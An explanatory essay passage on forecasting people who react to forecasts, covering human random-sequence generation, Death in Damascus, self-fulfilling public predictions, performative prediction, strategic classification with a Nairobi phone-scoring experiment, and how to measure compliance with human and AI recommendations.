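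People are poor at making random choices in their heads. They switch too often and avoid long runs of the same choice, as Wong, Merholz and Maoz (2021) explain in *Characterizing human random-sequence generation*. In 100 tosses, a fair coin gives a run of five or more identical results about 97% of the time, but many people would think such a run looked wrong. If someone switches on 60% of rounds, a program that always predicts a switch will be right 60% of the time.

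Machines have exploited such habits since the 1950s. At Bell Labs, Claude Shannon built one from relays, simplifying an earlier design by D. W. Hagelbarger. LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)* describes how it sorted recent play into eight situations, based on whether the player had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether the player had switched choices between them. The machine recorded what the player did next in each situation and predicted that the player would do it again. *Challenging local realism with human choices* (2018) describes a later program that looks at up to three of the player's latest choices and finds what has most often followed them.

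*Predicting human-generated bitstreams using classical and quantum models* (2020) reports an average prediction accuracy of about 64% for people told to be random. A program that accurate would win a net 28 pennies per 100 rounds of matching pennies. Accuracy varied widely between people, though, and for a handful of them no program did better than chance.

People may choose more randomly when they have something to win. Wong and colleagues had 99 students play 200 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a computer that searched their past choices for patterns. They measured randomness by how far a program could compress each sequence, since repeated patterns take less space to store. During the game, the students' sequences were statistically indistinguishable from a computer's pseudo-random ones. Telling students that they had to be random to win made no further difference, and the improvement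 disappeared when the game ended. The 2020 study, by contrast, found little difference between sequences produced in a game and those produced outside one. The two studies used different tasks and measures, and a sequence that passes one test of randomness may still contain a pattern that another program can find.

A person who has trouble choosing randomly can use a physical device, such as a coin. *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness* (2026) suggests that people may have turned to such devices because they sensed the limits of their own randomness. Someone without a coin can check whether the seconds on a clock are odd or even. A planner can therefore expect to predict many people who try to be random without a device, but not those who use a good randomiser and follow it.

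### Death in Damascus

Sometimes people can't learn the prediction but trust the predictor so much that their own plans seem to reveal it. Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought an old story about this into decision theory in 1978. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death says he will come for the man tomorrow. Death goes to the place listed in his appointment book, which is based on very reliable predictions of where people will be. The man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and he will survive only if Death goes to the other city.

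Suppose the book is right 90% of the time, and let $p$ be the man's own estimate of the chance that he will go to Aleppo. He then thinks Death will be in Aleppo with probability

$$0.9p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.$$

If he is sure that he will flee, $p$ is 1, and he thinks there is a 90% chance that Death will be in Aleppo, so staying in Damascus looks much safer. But if he becomes sure that he will stay, $p$ falls to 0, the chance that Death will be in Damascus rises to 90%, and Aleppo looks safer. Whichever city he leans towards looks more dangerous, and the two look equally safe only when he thinks he is equally likely to stay or flee.

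The calculation treats the entry in the book as fixed, so the man's choice can't change it. Causal decision theory, which compares options by what they would bring about, recommends reasoning this way. Evidential decision theory compares options by how good it would be to learn that one had chosen them. Under this theory, the man has a 10% chance of survival in either city, so the two cities rate equally and his preference doesn't swing back and forth.

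The man can be undecided and still be predictable. If the book can predict how his deliberation will end, he has only a 10% chance of surviving, even if it feels like 50% to him. If he lets a coin toss decide, and the book can't predict the toss, his chance really is 50%.

Some philosophers doubt that people should use predictions of their own actions as reasons at all. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* quotes one of them, James Joyce, who holds that it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should", and argues in reply that someone like Bob, who enjoys defying predictions, can reasonably take them into account. The man in Damascus has a more ordinary reason to consider his own inclination, which matters to him only as evidence of where Death will be.

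Keeping a prediction secret therefore does not fully prevent people from defying it. If tax inspectors are known for predicting where people hide money, a person may abandon a favourite hiding place because they expect the inspectors to look there.

### Whether they can find out, and whether they care

A planner needs to know whether the person can learn the prediction in time to change course and whether they have a reason to defy it. It rarely has to settle whether anyone is unpredictable in principle.

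People can learn a prediction from what the planner does as well as from what it announces. A patient who arrives on time and finds somebody else booked into the same slot can guess that the clinic expected an absence. Scriven concluded from this that a predictor with secret information about an opponent should save it until there is a great deal to gain, because using it warns the opponent and makes later predictions less likely to succeed. If the clinic uses its forecast only after a patient's last chance to change plans, the patient can't defy it on that occasion, but may learn from it for the next.

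The inequality from the mountain passes helps to judge whether someone has a motive to defy a prediction. For a patient in pain, keeping the appointment is worth far more than proving a receptionist wrong, so the patient will probably come whatever the forecast was. A patient who turns down an evening slot because of childcare isn't defying a prediction either, and may be quite easy to predict. If a patient learns that the clinic expects them to stay away and comes out of pride, the forecast is wrong, but the patient has still attended, as the clinic wanted.

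A fare dodger has a much stronger motive, because travelling free depends on avoiding the inspectors. Suppose one team of inspectors can cover either of two stations. If a model sends them to the station where they caught more people last month, regular dodgers will soon use the other one. If the inspectors toss a coin each morning, they will be at a dodger's station half the time, even if the dodger knows how they decide. When people can learn the prediction and gain by defying it, a planner does better with a plan that works tolerably well whatever they do, which may need to include some randomness.

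Where the motive is unclear, the clinic can run a small experiment. It records a forecast for every patient, then shows a randomly chosen half their forecasts while they can still change their plans. If the forecasts are right for 80% of the patients who didn't see them and 65% of those who did, showing them lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points. This difference combines every reaction to the forecast, including going along with it, so the clinic should also check whether some groups became harder to predict while others became easier.

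## Allowing for a population that reacts to the model

The people in a population rarely all change their minds at once. When a new poll comes out, only a few voters change their plans, and a forecaster who knows roughly how many will do so can allow for them in advance.

### A forecast that stays true after people read it

Two papers from 1954 showed when a public prediction can turn out to be correct. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied the price of a commodity, and Herbert Simon studied elections. According to Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, all three wanted to refute the view that social scientists cannot make correct public predictions.

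Let $P$ be the published forecast of a candidate's share of the vote, and $R(P)$ the share the candidate gets after voters have read it. The forecast is correct if $R(P) = P$. The candidate can't get less than 0% or more than 100%, so a forecast of 0% can't be too high and a forecast of 100% can't be too low. If $R$ is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the result jump, then at least one forecast from 0% to 100% must be correct. Grunberg and Modigliani, and also Simon, used a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also covers several forecasts at once.

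Suppose a candidate would get 52% of the vote if the forecast showed a tie. For every point by which the forecast exceeds 50%, the candidate loses 0.4 points, perhaps because supporters feel safe and stay at home:

$$R(P) = 0.52 - 0.4\,(P - 0.5)$$

If the pollster publishes a forecast of 52%, the candidate will get 51.2%. The correct forecast is 0.72/1.4, or about 51.4%. The pollster could also find it over a series of similar elections by publishing each result as the forecast for the next. The results would be 51.2%, 51.5% and 51.4%, approaching the correct forecast because each error is 40% as large as the one before.

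Suppose voters react more strongly, and the 0.4 becomes 1.5. There is still a correct forecast, 50.8%. But a pollster who starts at 52% and then publishes each result as the next forecast will see results of 49%, 53.5%, 46.8% and 56.9%. Each error is 1.5 times as large as the last, until the forecasts swing between 0% and 100%.

The pollster can avoid this by correcting less. If the forecast was 52% and the result was 49%, moving two fifths of the way towards the result gives a new forecast of 50.8%, which will match the next result. Repeated corrections by any fraction below four fifths would eventually bring the forecast to the same figure. But a pollster who doesn't know how strongly voters react can't be sure which fractions will work.

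### When the correct forecast is missing or out of reach

Critics of Simon's proof have objected to the assumption of continuity, since votes come in whole numbers. The objection hardly matters if a million voters each change their minds at a slightly different forecast, because the pollster can then get within one vote of the result, but it matters a great deal if many voters react to the same threshold. Suppose the candidate gets 55% when the forecast is 50% or lower, and 45% when it is higher. Then every forecast is wrong, and the pollster's best option is to publish 50% and miss by five points. A jump at 50% is plausible because newspapers tend to report who is ahead rather than by exactly how much, but only evidence about real voters could show whether it happens.

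Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. This can happen even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster has to know $R$ to calculate it. Palacio-Vera points out that this includes knowing how much people will believe the forecast. If only half the voters in the first election believe it, the candidate loses 0.2 points instead of 0.4 for each point the forecast is above 50%, and the correct forecast rises from 51.4% to 51.7%.

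That is a small difference, but it can be much larger when people copy one another. Suppose voters like to back a winner, and the candidate gains 0.9 points for every point the forecast is above 50%. The correct forecast is then 70% if everyone believes it, but 53.6% if only half do.

Palacio-Vera builds a model around this contrast. "Trackers" do what they expect most others to do, like bank customers who withdraw their savings because they think other customers will. "Hermits" do the opposite, like drivers who avoid the road they expect to be busy. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecast, any forecast comes true, even one the forecaster made up. If they believe it only partly, the public forecast can be wrong, but a forecaster who knows how much people believe it can still privately predict the correct result. For example, a forecaster who announces that seven eighths of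 people will cooperate, knowing that only half that number will, can privately predict seven sixteenths.

When everyone is a hermit, the result depends on how people learn. If they expect the last result to repeat, they overreact together, and the numbers keep swinging for ever. If they correct only part of their last error, the swings die down and behaviour settles at a level that depends on people's incentives. A forecaster who knows those incentives can then be right in the end even if people only half believe the forecast. The forecaster's main difficulty is therefore working out what people's incentives will lead them to do when there are enough hermits, and getting people to believe the forecast when dealing with trackers. These results depend on a simple rule for how people revise their expectations, which Palacio-Vera assumes rather than measures.

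Real electorates contain both voters who move towards the leading party and voters who move towards a trailing one. *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, by Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, describes these shifts as the bandwagon effect and the underdog effect. Researchers disagree about how strong each effect is, so a pollster may not know which way to adjust a forecast.

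### Models that change their own data

A machine-learning model may score thousands of people, and each score can affect how an organisation treats the person. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), a group that included Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, worked out the mathematics in an earlier paper that was also called *Performative Prediction*. They write $\theta$ for the model's settings, and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of cases that results from using a model with those settings. If $\ell(Z;\theta)$ is the model's error on a case $Z$, a model is stable if

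$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,[\ell(Z;\theta)]$$

and optimal if

$$\theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,[\ell(Z;\theta)].$$

Here "arg min" means the settings that make the average error smallest. A stable model has the smallest average error on the data that result from its use, so retraining it on those data changes nothing. An optimal model has the smallest average error when each model is tested on the data that would result from its own use.

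One of their examples, about a biased coin, also works for an invented clinic. Half the patients have missed an appointment before. Without a model, 70% of them would miss the next one, compared with 30% of the other patients. The clinic gives worse slots to patients with high forecasts and better slots to those with low ones. This moves each group's true rate further from 50%, by a fifth of the gap between its forecast and 50%.

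The first model forecasts that 70% of the less reliable group will stay away, and 74% do. The clinic retrains the model, which now forecasts 74%, and 74.8% stay away. With further retraining, the forecasts soon settle at 75% for this group and 25% for the other. This stable model has an average squared error of 0.1875.

The optimal model, meaning the one with the smallest average squared error, forecasts 83.3% and 16.7%. The true rates are then 76.7% and 23.3%, so the forecasts are too extreme. The error still falls to 0.1833, because the forecasts have pushed both groups further from 50%, which makes patients easier to predict. A clinic wouldn't want to predict its unreliable patients better by making them even less reliable, so a planner who cares about attendance has to measure it directly.

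Perdomo and colleagues also found a condition under which repeated retraining converges to a single stable model:

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The number $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can move when the model's settings change by one unit. For the error function, $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature around its lowest point, and $\beta$ limits how quickly its slope changes when the settings or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between two models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so if this ratio is less than one, the distance shrinks toward zero with repeated retraining.

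For a forecast of a single number with squared error, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are equal, so the condition is that the outcome moves less than the forecast does. The first election, with a reaction of 0.4, meets this condition, but the second, with 1.5, doesn't. Retraining can sometimes work when the condition fails, but it isn't guaranteed to. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a threshold, like the voters who react at 50%, in which no stable model exists and retraining alternates forever between forecasts of 0 and 1. They also show that stable and optimal models are close together when people react weakly and the error function meets certain conditions, so a planner who retrains until the model stops changing may lose little accuracy.

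*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a later survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), sorts problems by how much the planner knows about how the data respond to the model. If the planner knows enough to simulate the response, it can try many rounds of retraining on a computer before anyone sees the model. Otherwise it has to learn from real deployments. Kehrenberg and colleagues also explain why optimal models are hard to recognise. A planner can check that a model is stable just by retraining it on the data that its deployment produced, but to check that it is optimal, the planner has to know how every alternative would have performed on the data that the alternative would have produced.

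The original theory assumes that people respond to each model as if it were the first. But patients who had to wait because the clinic double-booked their slot may stay resentful after the clinic changes its model. Newer versions of the theory let people's response depend on what happened before.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews 84 works and proposes a simple grid on which practitioners rate how strongly a model influences its surroundings and how serious the consequences are. The ratings help them decide how much human or automatic intervention the model needs. The grid is less exact than the inequality, but a clinic could use it before it has any data on how patients react.

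### Old patterns under new rules

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made a more general argument about government policy, now known as the Lucas critique. A pattern in past data may exist only because people expected the old policy to continue. If the government uses the pattern to choose a new policy, people's expectations change and the pattern may disappear.

Suppose the clinic has always sent patients back to their family doctor after two missed appointments. Its records show that patients who miss one appointment almost never miss the next, so the manager concludes that the rule is unnecessary and drops it. Patients who were careful because of the rule now have less reason to be, and many more of them miss a second appointment. The records were accurate and nobody tried to deceive the clinic, but the records only showed how patients behaved under the rule. To predict the effect of dropping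 it, the manager needed to know why patients who missed one appointment kept the next.

People may also deliberately change what a model measures, a problem researchers call strategic classification. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) mentions a census that asked about flat-screen televisions. In a follow-up survey, people under-reported owning one by 16% to seem poorer. Lenders who score people by how they use their phones face the same problem. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) retells the story of a fraudster who spent months testing a lender's system with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day and vanished.

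*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains how strategic classification differs from performative prediction. In their work on performative prediction, Perdomo and colleagues assume that the data change smoothly with the model, and they don't need to know why. Most research on strategic classification starts from what people want and how hard it is for them to change.

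In the simplest version, a rule pays a person $w$ for each unit of some behaviour, such as sending a text. The person would naturally send $x$ texts, and the cost of departing from that number by $d$ texts is $\tfrac{1}{2}cd^2$. The person then does best to send

$$x^* = x + \frac{w}{c}$$

texts. If everyone had the same $c$, everyone would send the same number of extra texts, and the planner could simply subtract them. The harm comes from differences between people. Someone who finds it easy to send extra texts will look like someone who naturally sends many, and the planner can't tell them apart.

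Sometimes people respond to a model in ways that the planner welcomes. A student who studies to pass an exam also learns the subject. But a family that buys books because a school's model counts them may never read them. The usual models of strategic classification cover only cases like the family's, in which the measure changes but what the planner cares about does not.

One solution is to choose the rule with the reaction in mind. If $y$ is the payment that the planner would like to make to each person, it looks for the numbers $a$ and $w$ that minimise

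$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(y - a - w\,(x + w/c)\big)^2\Big].$$

A standard method leaves out the term $w/c$. In a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, a standard rule had an average squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded to it. Retraining made the rule swing between two bad versions, and after a thousand rounds the error was still above 1,000, even though the rule seemed to fit the latest data well at every stage. A rule that allowed for the reaction had an error of about 7. However, Björkegren and colleagues chose the numbers to show how badly a standard rule can do, and the simulated people behaved exactly as the method that allows for the reaction assumes, so that method still had to be tested on actual people.

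### The Kenyan phone experiment

Björkegren and colleagues ran that test in Nairobi with 1,557 smartphone owners. Financial regulations prevented them from making real loans, so they built an app that recorded how people used their phones and paid them based on that use. The app collected more than 1,000 measures, such as the number of calls and texts, but not what people said or wrote in them. At the start, participants answered a survey about their income and other characteristics, which gave the researchers the true values to predict from the app's data.

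Each week the app set every participant a challenge. In some weeks people received a fixed payment whatever they did, which showed their natural behaviour. In others the app paid them for one randomly chosen behaviour, for instance 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, which showed how easily they could change it. Texts were much easier to change than calls, and outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones. The estimates imply that a reward of one shilling per text would lead a typical person to send about 29 more texts a week, while one shilling per call would lead to only about two more calls. People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour, with someone at the 90th percentile finding it twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

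In the last part of the experiment, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that they were, for example, high earners. The researchers randomly varied whether the app used a standard rule or a robust one that allowed for people's reactions, and whether it kept the rule secret or showed people the formula and a calculator for trying out different behaviour. Nobody who had seen a formula later got a secret challenge about the same characteristic (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026, online appendix).

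The standard rule for income paid 0.63 shillings for each call made and 0.07 for each text received, and deducted 0.40 for each text sent. The robust rule paid 0.54 for each call and deducted only 0.11 for each text sent, plus 0.12 for each text sent or received in the evening. It therefore relied less on the behaviour that people could most easily change.

The table gives the typical error of each payment, measured as the root mean squared difference in dollars between what the app paid and what it would have paid if it had known the person's true characteristic. The figures combine all the characteristics the app tried to guess.

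| Situation | Standard rules | Robust rules |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated from weeks with no reward for changing behaviour | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Real payments, rule secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Real payments, rule published | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Publishing the standard rules increased their error by 23%. The published robust rules had only 9.3% more error than the standard rules had when kept secret. A robust rule therefore loses a little accuracy if nobody reacts, but prevents a much larger loss when people know the formula.

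When the rules were secret, the two kinds of rule did about equally well. People who knew only what the app was trying to guess were bad at gaming it. About 39% of the estimated changes in their behaviour were in the direction that the rule rewarded, compared with about 75% when people saw the formula. Secrecy worked in these week-long challenges, but it may work less well when people have months, as the fraudster with 30 SIM cards did.

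The researchers' model of behaviour overestimated how effectively people would game the published standard rules. It predicted an error of $7.78 for those rules, but the actual error was $4.64. Its prediction for the robust rules was close, at $4.02 compared with an actual error of $4.13. A planner can therefore choose a better rule using a model that overestimates how much people will react, provided the model correctly identifies which behaviours are easiest to change.

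Phone use also predicted people's characteristics poorly, explaining only about 3% of the variation in income even when nobody had a reason to change their behaviour. The experiment is good evidence that planners can make rules harder to game, but a lender would still need better information to decide whom to lend to. The rewards in the experiment were small, and people might try harder to game the rules for a large loan.

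Measuring how hard each behaviour is to change took months of paid challenges, and the 2026 appendix considers whether a survey could replace them. The researchers asked people how much they would change their behaviour for a given reward, and built new rules from the answers. According to their model, these rules would have achieved about four fifths of the improvement in guessing income, but none of the improvement in guessing intelligence. They did not try the rules on real people.

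### Releasing a model in stages

A planner can't tell whether people are reacting to a model just by checking its accuracy. Fybish and Susnjak give two examples from hospitals. If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death then makes the forecast look right. If a model predicts that a patient will soon return to hospital, a follow-up visit may prevent this and make a useful forecast look wrong. A hospital that retrained the second model on the new records might decide that such patients were safe and stop the visits that had kept them well.

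The planner needs to know what would have happened without the model. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) calls the difference between outcomes with and without the model the deployment effect. The paper notes that the original theory of performative prediction can't define this effect, because the theory only compares situations in which some model is in use.

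Suppose an organisation with 20 clinics introduces the model at five of them, chosen at random, and at five more every three months. At the clinics still waiting, the model makes forecasts that nobody sees, which are private predictions in Grunberg and Modigliani's sense. It forecasts that patients will miss 20% of appointments at every clinic, but they miss 22% at the waiting clinics and 26% at those using the model. Two points of the error come from something that affected every clinic, such as worse bus services, and the other four are the estimated effect of using the model. Without the waiting clinics, the organisation might have attributed all six points to using the model. With so few clinics, it should also compare each one with its own past, because clinics differ for many other reasons.

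Randomizing by clinic is better than randomizing by patient. Patients at the same clinic compete for the same slots and talk to each other, so the model would also affect the comparison group.

The organisation can then look at what changed. If missed morning appointments appear on more patients' records, but only at clinics using the model, some patients may be missing them on purpose to get an evening slot. If the records look the same as before but patients with past missed appointments now stay away more often, the more likely cause is how the clinic treats them, for instance by double-booking their slots. The first problem calls for a rule that relies less on missed mornings, and the second calls for the clinic to treat these patients better.

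A small trial can miss reactions that take time or publicity. Few people will bother to work out how to game a model that five clinics use, but guides to gaming a national one may soon appear online. The organisation can test for this in advance by explaining the rule to patients at some of the clinics and keeping it secret at others, as in Nairobi. It should also keep a few clinics without the model after the main release, or it will have nothing to compare later results with. If the model clearly helps patients, those at the clinics without it will miss out, and the organisation could reduce this harm by changing which clinics go without.

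The stages also show whether the forecasts are converging with retraining. If they change by four points after the first stage and by one or two after the second, they probably are. If the changes are growing, the organisation should correct only part of the error each time, as the pollster did, or stop retraining until it understands how patients are reacting.

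## Measuring how far people follow recommendations

People may ignore a plan even if they aren't defying a forecast or gaming a model, and a planner can easily misjudge how often this happens. Without advice, every patient at the invented clinic chooses a morning appointment. If the clinic suggested a morning to every caller, they would all follow the suggestion, but the clinic would not learn how many would accept an evening.

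### Agreement is not compliance

Only recommendations that differ from baseline behaviour reveal anything about compliance. Suppose that at another clinic 30% of patients already choose evenings. The clinic starts to suggest an evening to everyone, and 65% now book one. If $A$ is the share of people who do what the planner recommended, and $m$ is the share who would have done it anyway, the compliance rate is

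$$\theta=\frac{A-m}{1-m}=\frac{0.65-0.30}{1-0.30}=0.5.$$

So 65% of patients agree with the suggestion, but the compliance rate is 50%. The formula assumes the suggestion doesn't discourage anyone who already wanted an evening.

Nobody can observe what a particular patient would have done without the recommendation, so the planner has to estimate $m$. It can leave a randomly chosen group without a recommendation, or it can ask people to choose first and then show them the recommendation. Asking first gives a baseline for each person, but some will stick to their first answer to be consistent, and others will change it only because they got a second look.

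People can also cite a recommendation because it supports what they already wanted to do. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts. In pretrial decisions, these judges cited risk scores selectively, to justify punitive choices that also relieved pressures such as heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. Counting the cases in which judge and score agreed would therefore overstate how often the score changed a decision.

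### The effect of offering and the effect of following

A planner usually wants to know what the recommended action achieves as well as how many people take it. Suppose a hospital recommends a daily walk to a randomly chosen half of its patients. Of those, 40% take up walking, and nobody in the other half does. Six months later, the average fitness score is 2 points higher in the half that got the recommendation. This is the effect of offering the advice. If all of it comes from the 40% who walk, they must have gained 5 points each on average, because 40% of 5 is 2. In general,

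$$\text{effect of following}=\frac{\text{difference in average outcome}}{\text{difference in share taking the action}}.$$

If 10% of the patients without the recommendation also took up walking, the difference between the two groups in the share who took it up would be 30 percentage points, and the effect of following the recommendation would be about 6.7 points.

The calculation needs several assumptions. The hospital must choose at random who gets the recommendation, and one patient's walking must not affect another's fitness. An appointment system breaks the second assumption, because a patient who takes an evening slot leaves one fewer for others. The recommendation must also not stop anyone from walking who would otherwise have walked. Finally, it must work only through the recommended action, which is the assumption that fails most often. If the hospital's letter also leads every patient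 who gets it to eat better, and this alone adds 1 point, walking accounts for only the other point, and the walkers gained 2.5 points from walking instead of 5.

Even when the assumptions hold, the 5 points apply only to people whom the recommendation persuaded. Those who refused may have bad knees and might gain nothing, so doubling the compliance rate might not double the benefit.

Comparing people who followed advice with people who didn't can mislead, because the two groups may have differed from the start. Patients who take up walking, for example, may already have been more determined to get fit. The same problem arises when people choose whether to see advice. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) gave 3,793 adults in Britain and America four scenarios designed to trigger well-known biases, such as a reluctance to abandon something they had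 already paid for. One group got no AI advice, another had to click to see it, a third saw it automatically, and a fourth saw advice that encouraged them to reflect. The effect of offering advice is the difference between the whole group that could click and the group that got no advice. Comparing only those who clicked with those who didn't would mix the effect of the advice with whatever made people click, such as being unsure of the answer.

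### Three quarters said they had followed the advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest trials of AI advice, run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In the trial, 2,302 British adults talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

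The 59.5% comes from a control group that followed tips about hobbies, so the comparison shows that people acted on personal advice more often than on casual suggestions. It doesn't show how many would have seen a doctor or updated their CV without any advice, so the 59.5% is not a baseline in the sense of $m$. Participants also reported their own behaviour, and some may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The 75.6% is therefore better read as self-reported agreement than as a compliance rate.

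Differences between randomly assigned groups are more reliable, because such errors should affect the groups about equally. When the model had access to participants' personal details, 77.7% reported following its advice, compared with 73.6% when it did not. Luettgau and colleagues found no sign that people were more careful when more depended on the advice. More than 60% reported following even high-stakes advice, though the researchers did not assign the stakes at random, and few conversations involved very serious decisions.

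The study also shows that comparing people who followed advice with people who didn't can make the advice look more effective than it was. Those who followed the advice improved more in well-being than those who didn't, but the same was true of people given tips about their hobbies, and after two to three weeks the advice and hobby-tip groups as a whole did not differ. Perhaps people who were ready to change something in their lives were more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

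### Following halfway

A patient can only accept or refuse an evening slot. With many other recommendations, people can also follow them partly or change something the planner never mentioned. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separated these responses in an experiment with 400 South Korean employees who choose the investments in their own workplace pensions.

Participants divided an imaginary pension balance among 11 products after seeing each product's past returns and risk. They then saw one of two AI recommendations, assigned at random, and could revise their choice. Two versions of GPT-4 had produced the recommendations from the same information. The aggressive one put 60% of the money into high-risk products, and the conservative one put in 20%. Half the participants also saw a short paragraph explaining the recommendation. Participants received a bonus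 of between 500 and 30,000 won (roughly 40 cents to 20 dollars), based on a simulation of their final portfolio.

Some people might have revised their portfolios when they looked at the table again, whatever the advice. Showing two groups different recommendations makes it possible to separate these revisions from the effect of the advice. Such revisions should be the same on average in both groups, so any difference between the groups' final portfolios must come from the advice. On average, people who saw the aggressive recommendation ended up with 13.7 percentage points more in high-risk products than people who saw the conservative one. The recommendations themselves differed by 40 points, so the difference between the portfolios was about 34% as large. Across all 11 products together, the figure was 37%, with a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points either way.

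The average could conceal a third of people copying the advice exactly while everyone else ignored it. To find out, Choi and colleagues split each person's revision into two parts:

$$\text{final}=\text{initial}+\beta\,(\text{recommended}-\text{initial})+\text{other changes}$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of the recommended move that the person made. For example, somebody starts with all their money in savings, and the AI recommends 60% savings and 40% shares. Going halfway would mean 80% savings and 20% shares. If the person instead chooses 75% savings, 15% shares and 10% bonds, $\beta$ is still one half. Compared with going halfway, they took 5 points each from savings and shares and put 10% into bonds, which the AI did not recommend.

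In the experiment, 19% of participants changed nothing. Of the 81% who revised, 95% moved toward the advice, and on average they made about half of the recommended move. They also made changes of their own, which accounted for nearly half of the revision, measured by squared distance.

The explanatory paragraph had no detectable effect. The difference between portfolios was 41% as large as the difference between recommendations when people were given the paragraph, and 32% as large when they weren't. This gap could easily be due to chance, though the experiment can't rule out a modest effect. A longer explanation or a chance to ask questions might have worked better.

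The advice changed how much risk people took but did not detectably improve the return they could expect for that risk. The choice between two reasonable recommendations therefore mattered, even though people followed neither fully. The models date from 2024, but participants knew only that an AI system had produced the numbers, so the result is better evidence about how people treat such advice than about those models.

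### Doctors who adapted poor advice

Following advice partly can be better than following it fully if the advice is poor. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) examines decisions about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. These include how much fluid to give and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The study's AI system looked up similar past patients and recommended the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. Its recommendations seemed better than doctors' actual decisions across 6,928 past patients, but this advantage disappeared in several kinds of complex case.

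The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians written descriptions of complex cases, with 14 to 16 possible treatments for each. Five sepsis experts had already rated every treatment. Each physician decided one case without AI and the others with one of three kinds of advice.

Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose exactly that treatment in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% of unaided decisions. By the formula above, this is a compliance rate of about 20%. The increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor, so physicians did not clearly recognise which recommendations to reject. When the advice was poor, they also chose a treatment one step away from the recommended one in 38.8% of decisions, up from 25.5% without AI, although this increase could be due to chance.

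Yet they chose one of the experts' top-rated treatments 56.3% of the time, whereas always following the AI would have done so only 31.8% of the time. Much of the gap comes from physicians choosing neighbouring treatments, which were far more likely to be top-rated than treatments further away when the advice was poor. Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation" and suggest that a surprising recommendation made physicians reconsider the case and then move towards the advice without accepting all of it. Unaided physicians made a top-rated choice 47.1% of the time, so the advice may have helped, but the difference was not statistically significant.

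The calculation for the walkers does not work here, because the advice also affected physicians who did not follow it. Dividing any improvement by the share who did follow it would credit them with other physicians' gains. A hospital that recorded only "followed" or "not followed" would miss this effect. It should record what the doctor did and, if possible, what the doctor intended to do before seeing the advice. The physicians in this study were making decisions about patients described on paper, and the experts' ratings are only a substitute for knowing who would have survived.

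### Whether overriding pays

A low compliance rate isn't necessarily bad, since people may have good reasons to override recommendations. To judge whether overrides help, a planner has to compare what happens when an override takes effect with what would have happened without it. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) made this comparison at an American car parts retailer. The retailer's software recommended that stores stop stocking products that sold poorly, but the merchants who chose the stock could keep them. According to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, the merchants overrode 71.24% of the recommendations. They accepted the other 29%, but the compliance rate may be lower than that, because they might have dropped some of those products anyway.

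George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes how the company carried out the merchants' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others, chosen at random, for 12 months and more than 30,000 products. Stores that carried out the overrides were 5.77% less profitable. For new products, however, the overrides raised profit by more than 23%. The software had no sales history for these products, but the merchants could ask suppliers, who knew how well the parts were selling to car dealers. Most products were older, so the losses on those outweighed the gains on new ones.

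The trial compares software whose advice merchants can override with software whose decisions are final, so it doesn't show whether the software was better than having none. It also shows that a single average can be a poor guide to policy, because a ban on all overrides would have stopped merchants from using their knowledge of new products.

In bail decisions, the value of overriding an algorithm's recommendation depends on which judge does it. American judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, and the main risk is that a defendant will fail to appear in court or commit a new crime. If a judge detains someone the algorithm recommended releasing, nobody can find out whether that person would have done either. Records of released defendants alone can therefore make overrides look better or worse than they are. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova,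 Dobbie and Yang developed a method to estimate the missing outcomes and applied it to one American city between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges there saw a risk score and a release recommendation for each defendant, according to the NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

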